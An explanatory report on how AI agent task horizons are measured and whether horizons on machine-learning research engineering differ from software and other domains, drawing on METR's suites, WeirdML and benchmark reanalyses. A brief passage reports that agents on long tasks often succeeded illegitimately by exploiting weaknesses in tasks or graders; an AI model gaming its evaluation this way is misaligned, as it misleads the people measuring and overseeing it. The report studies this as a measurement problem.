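# AI task horizons on machine-learning research engineering compared with software engineering and other domains

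## What a task horizon measures and what the comparison asks

A task horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, timed people on most of them, and found that the horizon of the best available agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

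METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and reports one horizon for the mixture. That single horizon doesn't show whether agents do as well on the engineering work of AI research as on software in general. The difference matters because many forecasters of automated AI research extrapolate from METR's trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If agents lag on AI research, a forecast based on software in general will be too early. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also says that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills that AI masters.

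### Estimating a horizon

METR measures a task's length by contracting professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. This average suits quantities that vary by multiples. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without a usable baseline, researchers estimated the length.

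Agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its loop of actions. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and reduced each run to a success or a failure. Some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no natural end point, so they need a threshold score for success. For RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research-engineering tasks, the researchers set the task length at eight hours and the threshold at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

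The outcome for each agent is a record of successes and failures at many task lengths. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that statisticians also use to analyse examinations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. The logarithms are to base 2, so their difference is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

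The slope, β, determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−β). METR gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original suite, so a task twice as long has odds of success about 45% lower.

Fitting finds the h and β that make each agent's observed results most probable. The tasks must vary widely in length because tasks of a single length determine only one point on the curve, and many pairs of h and β give curves through that point.

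Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define an agent's q-horizon, for any success rate q, as the task length at which its success curve passes through q. They doubt that difficulty rises as evenly with the logarithm of human time as METR's formula assumes, but their definition requires only that success fall steadily with length over a specified distribution of tasks. Because the horizon depends on that distribution, an agent has one horizon on general software tasks and another on machine-learning tasks, and the two may differ.

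### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the agent's predicted chance of success is p = 1/(1 + exp(0.6 × 2)), or about 23%.

| Task length | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 doublings shorter | 86% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | none | 50% |
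| 8 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
| 32 hours | 3 doublings longer | 14% |

An agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a four-hour horizon fails about one in seven half-hour tasks but completes some tasks that take a person most of a working week.

A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter than h by the number of doublings that makes exp(β × doublings) equal 4. With β = 0.6, that number is the natural logarithm of 4 (1.386) divided by 0.6, or 2.31 doublings, which shortens four hours to about 48 minutes. The general formula for the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.386/β). In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the same quantity as h × (1/4)^(1/β). That version uses natural logarithms throughout, so a per-doubling slope must be divided by 0.693 before it is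 used in the formula.

The 80% horizon in the example is five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues at METR similarly found 80% horizons four to six times shorter across the agents they tested.

A comparison between domains also has to state the success rate, because horizons that match at one rate can differ at another if the slopes differ. For example, an agent could have a 50% horizon of four hours on both software and machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.6 on software and 0.4 on machine learning. Its 80% horizon would then be 48 minutes on software and only about 22 minutes on machine learning.

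### Common misreadings

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are a person's working time, not the agent's. They measure how difficult the task is. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go.

METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

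The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The people METR times also start each task without prior context, much as a new employee or freelance contractor would. On a small set of real coding issues from METR's own repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer four hours would take an insider between 13 and 48 minutes.

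In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. An agent could therefore perform well above or below the fitted curve on a whole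 category of work, and the overall horizon would not show it.

### Three kinds of work

General software engineering means building, repairing and converting programs, whatever their purpose. In one task from METR's original suite, the engineer receives example files in two data formats, works out the rules that connect them, and writes a Python script to do the conversion. The task takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

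Machine-learning research engineering is the practical work of writing, running, debugging and speeding up training code and experiments for AI research. One of the RE-Bench tasks that METR lists is a small scaling-law problem. A scaling law is a fitted rule that predicts a large model's performance from small training runs, so the engineer has to run small experiments, fit the rule and commit to a prediction. The work is still programming, but part of the difficulty is deciding which experiments to run and interpreting noisy results.

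Research judgement means choosing what to study, designing a test of it, and telling whether a result is sound or useful. METR's latest report on horizons, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers such work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one exercise in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Code can run without errors and still measure nothing of interest, and it takes an experienced reader to notice.

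The boundary between software engineering and machine-learning tasks is not sharp. In another task from METR's original suite, the engineer writes custom code for graphics processors to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement. The tool is for finance, but people who train large models need much the same skill. A comparison between the two domains therefore depends partly on how tasks like this one are classified.

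There is reason to expect agents to find research engineering more like software engineering than like research judgement. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the outcome automatically. Coding meets that condition, as does much of machine-learning engineering, since a program can measure whether a training script reaches a lower error. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This argument only suggests what to expect, however, and machine-learning experiments can also be slow, costly and ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which include those without clear feedback, than on other tasks of the same length.

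Task horizons can be compared across domains because they are measured in human time, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* describes as a common currency for very different kinds of task. But how long a task takes depends on the skill of the people timed. If the people timed on machine-learning tasks are slower relative to the best in their field than the people timed on software tasks, the machine-learning tasks will look longer than they should, and so will an agent's horizon on them. METR says that its software contractors had more experience than its machine-learning contractors, which may have inflated the machine-learning horizons relative to the software ones by an unknown amount.

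### Level and growth

Machine-learning horizons can match software horizons in level or in doubling time. The levels match if, on a given date, an agent's horizon is as long on machine-learning tasks as on software tasks. The doubling times match if the best available horizon takes the same amount of calendar time to double in both domains. The two domains could have equal levels today but grow at different rates, or grow at the same rate with a large and permanent difference in level.

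Researchers also estimate the two quantities in separate steps. The logistic fit gives a level for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian stress that this statistical model does not include release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than an assumption of the method. To obtain a doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line.

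If both domains have the same doubling time D, a difference in level translates into a delay. Let the software horizon be k times the machine-learning horizon. The machine-learning horizon has to grow by a factor of k to reach the level that software has today, which takes log₂ k doublings, each lasting D. Hence:

lag = D × log₂ k

A factor of eight is three doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months in both domains, machine learning would trail software by one year for as long as both trends held. That doubling time is realistic, since METR (2026) measured 131 days for models released since 2023, using its enlarged 2026 suite.

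A large ratio between horizons can correspond to a fairly short delay. The clearest known example is computer use, meaning the operation of a computer through its screen or browser. METR estimated that horizons there were about 50 times shorter than in mathematics, science questions and software, with a similar doubling time. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months each, which is consistent with METR's own description of computer use as about two years behind.

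Small measured differences in horizon level between domains mean little. METR puts the usual error on a single horizon at about a factor of two either way, which at this pace amounts to four months of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that a systematic error in human completion times as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error affected only one domain's timings, it would create an apparent lag of nearly five months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis. Kwa and colleagues likewise place more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon, since a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. Comparisons of growth should therefore be more reliable than comparisons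 of level, provided that each domain has enough tasks to support its own trend.

When the doubling times differ, the lag is no longer constant. If D_S and D_M are the doubling times for software and machine learning, and k₀ is the initial ratio of the software horizon to the machine-learning horizon, then the ratio after a time T is k₀ × 2^(T/D_S − T/D_M). For example, if the software horizon doubles every four months and the machine-learning horizon every six, they grow eightfold and fourfold in a year. The ratio between them then doubles annually, and two horizons that started equal differ by a factor of eight after three years. If the machine-learning horizon instead doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, and an initial eightfold deficit would disappear in three years. A measurement on a single date gives the ratio but doesn't show whether the lag is growing,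 shrinking or steady. Determining that requires measuring horizons in both domains for several generations of models.

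## Horizons from task suites that include machine-learning work

METR has measured horizons over several generations of models, but on a mixture of domains. Its headline figure includes machine-learning tasks, so comparing it with a machine-learning horizon compares the whole mixture with one part of it. The figure is easily mistaken for a software-engineering horizon. Nguyen and Fithian, for instance, describe all 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite as software engineering, although one of their two sample instructions is "train this classifier".

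Another series of horizons comes from WeirdML, a benchmark that covers only machine learning. Nobody has timed people on its tasks, so the human completion times are estimates.

### What the original suite contains

TH1, the task suite that METR introduced in March 2025, combines three collections. The shortest tasks are the 66 in SWAA, which Kwa and colleagues wrote for the suite. Each is a small step of software work that takes a person less than a minute. The other 104 tasks come from HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST covers a broad range of software, machine-learning and security work, and supplies most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours. RE-Bench adds research-engineering tasks with a nominal length of eight hours.

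SWAA has little to do with AI research, but it supplies the shortest tasks on the scale. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, a METR researcher explained that the team added SWAA as a test, because the extra data would have weakened the link between human time and success if models were no better at quick tasks than at slow ones. Another commenter removed SWAA and found that success fell with task length at almost the same rate as before, but human time explained only about half of the variation between tasks, down from 83%. Over the task lengths that matter for current models, other factors could therefore explain much of the variation in difficulty, and a task's field could be one of them.

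METR's results page does not count tasks by field, and its TH1.1 announcement counts them only by length. The LessWrong critique reviewed the published descriptions of HCAST tasks lasting between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and found mostly security contests and machine-learning engineering. RE-Bench adds machine-learning tasks at eight hours, so machine learning appears to be more common among the long tasks than among the short ones.

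If so, the pooled trend partly mixes the effect of task length with the effect of domain. An early model such as GPT-4, with a horizon of a few minutes, failed nearly all the long tasks, so its horizon depended mainly on short ones. A model with a horizon of several hours passes most short tasks, so its horizon depends on longer ones, a larger share of which involve machine learning and security. If agents did worse on machine learning than on other work of the same length, the pooled horizon would grow more slowly than a pure software horizon, and it would grow faster if they did better.

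Separate horizons for each field would allow a direct comparison, but METR reports none on its results page or in its TH1.1 announcement. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis doesn't either, since each of their statistical models fits one success curve per AI across the whole suite. METR publishes its raw data, so anyone could attempt the split, but the result would be imprecise. GPT-5's 95% interval on all 228 tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes, or about two doublings. If a third of the tasks were machine learning and each carried as much information as the rest, the interval for machine learning alone would be √3 times wider on the logarithmic scale, because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. That is about 3.5 doublings, which puts the upper end at more than eleven times the lower end. A twofold difference between the machine-learning and software horizons,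 in either direction, would be within the statistical error.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The best available horizon rose from about one hour in early 2025 to nearly five hours by the end of the year. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 TH1 tasks had lengths between one and four hours, so a year of apparent progress depended heavily on how models did on those 14. Only six were longer than two hours, and according to the critique, most of these were capture-the-flag contests, security exercises in which the contestant breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

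Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, illustrates the problem. METR first estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, which on its own would suggest a horizon well over an hour. But it failed every task between two and four hours long, and fitting a single curve to both results lowered the estimate. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on security work because of its potential for misuse. If so, a weakness in security lowered the overall estimate, and the model's horizon on the remaining tasks, including machine learning, was longer than 59 minutes.

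The distortion could also be in the opposite direction. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and according to the critique, OpenAI openly trains its Codex coding models for security contests and machine-learning engineering. A developer that collected practice problems in one of these fields would raise its pooled horizon even if its models improved at nothing else. It could do this without targeting METR's suite, since both skills are commercially useful.

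A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. A commenter on the critique gives overall scores of about 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their horizons in TH1 were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. Opus 4.5 thus had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 with a score only five percentage points higher, which is equivalent to eight or nine of the 170 tasks. An improvement confined to a few security contests could look like several months of general progress.

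METR's researchers accepted much of this criticism. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons people overrate the measure. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa regards much of the criticism as a valid response to misinterpretations. He adds that the measure's error, usually about a factor of two in either direction, is larger for models as capable as Opus 4.5.

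A METR employee, speaking personally, defended the long-run trend. He refitted the data with a different curve and still found exponential growth, which he attributed to tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and to models' overall scores rising at a roughly steady rate. This answers the criticism that the choice of curve created the trend. It is a weaker answer to the criticism about domains, because steadily rising scores could still come from whichever fields developers were training for.

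METR's confidence intervals address only part of this difficulty. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve each time. A task family is a group of closely related tasks, and TH1.1 has 79 of them. This procedure measures how much the horizon depends on which 14 tasks happened to be chosen. But if the suite has too many security contests between two and four hours, most of the random samples will too. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families, which prevents a set of near-duplicates from dominating the fit but wouldn't prevent a dozen unrelated security families from doing so.

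### What changed in TH1.1

In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, a larger version of the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, usually because a description was confusing, cheating could earn a score, or the scoring program had errors. All 73 additions came from HCAST, so RE-Bench tasks became a smaller share of the suite.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
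| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-5 (95% interval) | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The enlarged suite offers a partial check on the objection about few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose only from 56 to 60 minutes, so METR's low figure for it was not just a result of which tasks were in the old suite. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, however, and o3's by 29%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Nearly all of these changes lie within the original confidence intervals. The two suites also share most of their tasks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between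 independent suites would be.

Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR had also switched to different software for running the agents, but this played a small part. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, each model's horizon differed by only a few minutes between the two. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

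METR changed part of one suite, kept the same general subject matter, tested almost the same models, and got a doubling time a fifth shorter. If doubling times on a machine-learning benchmark and a software benchmark differed by that much, the choice of tasks could explain the difference. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new trend instead of re-running those models.

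The long tasks call for particular caution because METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. It relies on estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, only 29% of tasks lack valid measurements, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Measurements are missing mostly because they are expensive to collect. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For machine-learning tasks, those specialists would have to be machine-learning engineers.

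### Reaching the top of the scale

Within weeks of the release of TH1.1, the best models were completing most of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses.

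An interval that wide is expected near the top of a suite, because the fitting method needs tasks on both sides of the point where success falls to 50%. When an agent passes most of the tasks, there are few failures to help locate that point, and small changes in the data or the method can move the estimate a lot. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* records that METR initially reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to 12.0 after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable.

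Cheating is also a larger concern on long tasks. Metavert relays a METR finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparently successful runs illegitimate, typically because the agent had exploited a weakness in the task or its grader. Counting such runs as successes would overstate the agent's horizon. If rejecting them at every task length lowered a 50% success rate to 42%, an agent with a slope of 0.6 would lose about half a doubling, making its horizon roughly 30% shorter. METR checks runs for cheating and changes the scores of those its reviewers reject, but it can't correct cheating that it doesn't detect.

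The TH1.1 results give a weak indication about machine learning. RE-Bench tasks are eight hours long, which is shorter than the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, so if the model had been very poor at long machine-learning tasks, its failures on RE-Bench would have lowered the pooled horizon. But RE-Bench is a small part of the 228 tasks, and strong results on long HCAST tasks could have outweighed even a serious weakness. The pooled horizon is therefore evidence against a total failure on machine learning, but it provides little evidence about a lag of a factor of two or three.

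### TH2

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that a new suite was needed because most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. The new suite, TH2, followed in November. Kinniment and colleagues conclude from evaluations of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

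Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It is harder to tell whether growth has sped up. Using TH1.1, METR measured a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. That corresponds to about sevenfold growth in a year, but the 95% interval of 107 to 161 days allows anything from about fivefold to more than tenfold. A new estimate could therefore differ a good deal from 131 days without showing a change of pace. Changing the task suite can also shift the estimate on its own, as the change to TH1.1 did.

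For TH2, METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. The continued gains are on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as those in coding and mathematics. Fast progress on such tasks is only indirect evidence about machine-learning research engineering.

In the November report, the exercise that is most clearly AI research asks models to design new evaluations. METR's researchers grade the designs themselves, so the results don't count towards a horizon based on automatic checking. In another exercise, models score philosophical arguments. This isn't machine learning, but it tests a kind of judgement that research also requires. A horizon based on automatic checking therefore leaves out the tasks most characteristic of research.

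### WeirdML, a machine-learning-only series

WeirdML tests models on 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the data are 1,000 clouds of 512 points each. Some points in each cloud trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shapes from labelled examples, then identifies them in new clouds. The program must be a single Python script that runs within two minutes on one graphics processor.

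These problems are small by the standards of an AI company, where a training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. But they require several of the same skills, such as choosing a method that suits the data, getting it to work, and using limited computing power well.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) uses language models' estimates of how long people would take on the tasks, because the benchmark's creator could not afford to time people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each received a description of the task, a list of the tools available to the imagined person, and examples of code that had achieved various scores. They then predicted how long the median AI researcher, working alone and without AI assistance, would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%.

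The five pass marks turn 17 tasks into 85 combinations of task and score, each with its own estimated human time. A run that scores 72% counts as a success at the 25%, 50% and 70% marks and as a failure at 90% and 95%. With about five runs per task and four time estimates for each combination, a typical model has around 1,700 data points for its logistic curve. These points are far from independent, since they all come from about 85 runs on 17 tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* allows for this by drawing whole tasks at random when it calculates the error.

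The resulting horizons in *WeirdML Time Horizons* rise from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview in September 2024 and 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A fit to ten successive leading models gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

| Model | WeirdML horizon | METR horizon (TH1.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 min | 3.5 min | 7 |
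| GPT-5 | 14.5 h | 3.6 h | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 h | 12.0 h | 3 |

If these estimates are taken at face value, agents have longer horizons on machine learning than on METR's mixture. GPT-5's horizon is about four times as long on machine learning, a difference of two doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, machine learning would be nearly nine months ahead of the mixture. The ratio falls from model to model, as it would if horizons on METR's mixture were growing somewhat faster than those on machine learning, but each horizon has a wide margin of error and the two GPT-4 figures may refer to different versions of the model.

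### How much of the gap is real?

The estimated human times could account for the whole gap between WeirdML's horizons and METR's. WeirdML's creator estimated the times for three of the tasks himself before looking at the language models' predictions. His estimates were about three times shorter than theirs at the 25% pass mark and eight times shorter at 95%. Dividing GPT-5's horizon of 14.5 hours by these factors gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 hours, which includes METR's 3.6. The same correction for Opus 4.6 gives 4.7 to 12.6 hours, compared with METR's 12.0. WeirdML therefore implies a machine-learning horizon anywhere from less than half as long as METR's pooled horizon to slightly longer, depending on which factor is more accurate.

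The creator's predictions cover only three of the 17 tasks, and nobody has tested them against a person doing the work. Because he designed the problems and knows what makes each one hard, he may find it hard to imagine how long a stranger would spend on false starts. Kwa and colleagues found that the maintainers of METR's code could be much faster than contractors working on it. The language models' estimates are also unreliable, sometimes differing from one another by more than a factor of ten. When the creator used his own predictions to recalibrate the whole series, the horizons came out remarkably close to METR's, which he thinks is probably a coincidence.

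The pass marks may also contribute. He fitted GPT-5's results separately for low marks (25% and 50%), the middle mark (70%) and high marks (90% and 95%), and the horizon was shorter at the high marks. If human time fully captured difficulty, all the fits would give the same horizon. The raw success rates show the same pattern, but part of the difference in horizons could be an artefact of the fitting. GPT-5 passes almost everything at the low marks and fails almost everything at the high ones, so those results give little information about where success falls to half.

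Including lenient pass marks therefore makes the WeirdML horizon longer than it would be if only near-complete solutions counted. The size of this effect is hard to establish and even harder to translate into METR's terms, because METR sets its pass mark for RE-Bench by people's average score, and it is unclear which WeirdML percentage would be equally demanding.

Correcting the human times would bring WeirdML into line with METR but make WeirdML's own horizons less consistent across pass marks. Dividing the times by eight at the highest mark and by three at the lowest would divide the corresponding horizons by the same factors, so the gap between strict and lenient marks would grow by a factor of up to 8/3, or about 2.7. Either the creator's predictions of human time are too low for the high scores, or agents are much weaker at the last part of a machine-learning problem than at work of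 the same length elsewhere in it.

His explanation suggests that the difference is real. One problem may need little code but a clever idea to reach 95%, while another needs a great deal of routine code to reach 50%. A person might take equally long on both, but an agent would have a large advantage on the routine one. On this account there is no single machine-learning horizon, because the horizon depends on how much of the work is routine. A domain comparison that used only moderate pass marks would overstate the agents' ability on machine learning.

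Two other design differences affect the comparison in opposite ways. WeirdML's imagined researcher has no AI assistance, whereas METR allowed the people it timed on RE-Bench to use language models. This help shortens human times and so shortens METR's horizons relative to WeirdML's. Models attempt WeirdML without external tools, according to *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. METR's agents do have tools, and giving them to models on WeirdML would presumably raise the models' scores and lengthen their horizons.

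The uncertainties are so large that the fourfold gap is poor evidence that agents are ahead on machine learning. The WeirdML results are compatible with equal horizons or a moderate gap in either direction. But a very large deficit, like the fiftyfold one METR found for computer use, is hard to believe for small, well-defined machine-learning problems, because GPT-5's horizon is still nearly two hours after the creator's largest correction.

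### Growth on WeirdML

Errors in human times affect the doubling time less, provided they are about equally large at every task length. The creator's correction is larger at high scores, which take longer to reach, so it compresses the long end of the scale, where the newest models are, more than the short end. This raises the doubling time from 4.8 to 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8.

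*WeirdML Time Horizons* compares its result with METR's seven-month doubling time for the period since 2019. A fairer comparison is the TH1.1 trend for models released since 2023, the period that WeirdML covers. That trend doubles every 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months that overlaps with both WeirdML estimates. Time horizons therefore grew at similar rates on machine learning and on METR's task mixture over these years, though possibly a little more slowly on machine learning.

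Horizon growth may have accelerated in some domains but not others. METR's horizons began to grow faster in 2024, but there is no visible change in the WeirdML series at that point. WeirdML's creator gives this little weight because only a couple of the models in his series are older than that. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, but did find it on three other measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Its data were also limited, with only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

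Epoch AI suggests an explanation based more on the benchmark's format than its subject. Developers have recently concentrated reinforcement learning on agents that use tools, and WeirdML doesn't provide any. If that is the reason, machine-learning engineering may have accelerated along with other software work in the settings where companies use agents, but WeirdML results would not show it. If machine learning itself is the reason, the software horizon has been growing faster than the machine-learning horizon since 2024. Running successive generations of models on the same 17 tasks with tools would help distinguish the two explanations.

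## Horizons estimated for other domains from existing benchmarks

The results from METR's suites and WeirdML are consistent with anything from equal horizons to a moderate gap between machine learning and other software work. Other domains help show which is more plausible, since much shorter horizons in machine learning would be surprising if horizons rarely differed much between technical fields.

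In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for fields ranging from contest mathematics to driving. It used published results from nine existing benchmarks rather than running new evaluations. Each benchmark had public scores for many leading models and at least a rough estimate of how long its tasks take people.

### Two ways to fit the curve

METR's standard method needs a success or failure result for every agent on every task. Public leaderboards usually give only an overall percentage, or sometimes one for each difficulty level. METR therefore used two estimators, depending on how much detail was available.

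For benchmarks with results by task or by difficulty level, METR used maximum likelihood to find the horizon h and slope β that make the observed scores most probable. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, has easy, medium and hard sections, whose typical lengths METR estimated at 8, 20 and 40 minutes. Suppose a model solves 90% of the easy problems, 59% of the medium ones and 26% of the hard ones. If every problem had its section's typical length, the best fit would be a horizon of 24 minutes and a slope of 1.4.

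A single overall score can't determine two unknowns. In that case METR fixed β at 0.6, the average from its original suite, and solved for h alone:

s = (1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ tᵢ)))

Here s is the model's score, N is the number of tasks, and tᵢ is the human time for task i. A longer horizon h raises the predicted success rate on every task, so only one value of h reproduces the score.

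This shortcut works well near the middle of a benchmark and badly at its edges. If all the tasks take people ten minutes, a model that scores 50% has a ten-minute horizon whatever the slope. For a model that scores 90%, the answer depends heavily on β:

| Assumed slope | Horizon of a model scoring 90% on ten-minute tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 hours |
| 0.6 | 2.1 hours |
| 1.2 | 36 minutes |

METR tested the shortcut on its own suite, where it already had full results. The two methods always agreed within a factor of two and usually within 25%. This test favoured the shortcut because the value of 0.6 came from the same suite. On LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper, the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini and made growth look faster than it was.

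METR also had to correct for guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction adds a floor, c, to the success curve:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

METR set c to zero for free-response questions and to 1/n for questions with n options. For AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000. A model should score 62.5%, not 50%, on four-option questions as long as its horizon. A model that scores 50% on hour-long four-option questions therefore has a horizon of 27 minutes, assuming a slope of 0.6.

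Finally, METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so small changes in score produce large changes in horizon. On tasks of equal length, an improvement in score from 50% to 60% would lengthen the horizon by 32% at a slope of 1 and by 60% at 0.6, and would triple it at 0.25.

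### Human times of uneven quality

Most tasks in METR's own suite have measured human times, but the evidence for human times on the other benchmarks is weaker. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Kwa timed himself until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels, and he got 24 of 28 right. His times for LiveCodeBench are rules of thumb from his practice for job interviews. For GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced multiple-choice science questions, METR averaged the times two experts recorded for each question.

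The human time estimates for these benchmarks also assume people of different skill levels. METR's AIME times are for a contestant who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, which would place them around the top 250 in the United States. METR notes that the times would be shorter if it used the best contestants instead.

For three benchmarks, METR lengthened the human times to account for failed attempts. It defined a task's length as the total time people would spend if they tried it one after another until somebody succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, this is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. People complete about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, so the adjustment lengthens its task times by 38%.

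The effect on AIME is much larger. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, so questions in the three-hour exam range from about 5 to 24 minutes. It estimated that its reference contestant would solve the first question 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. The contestant would therefore need ten attempts on average to solve the last question, which raises its adjusted length to about four hours.

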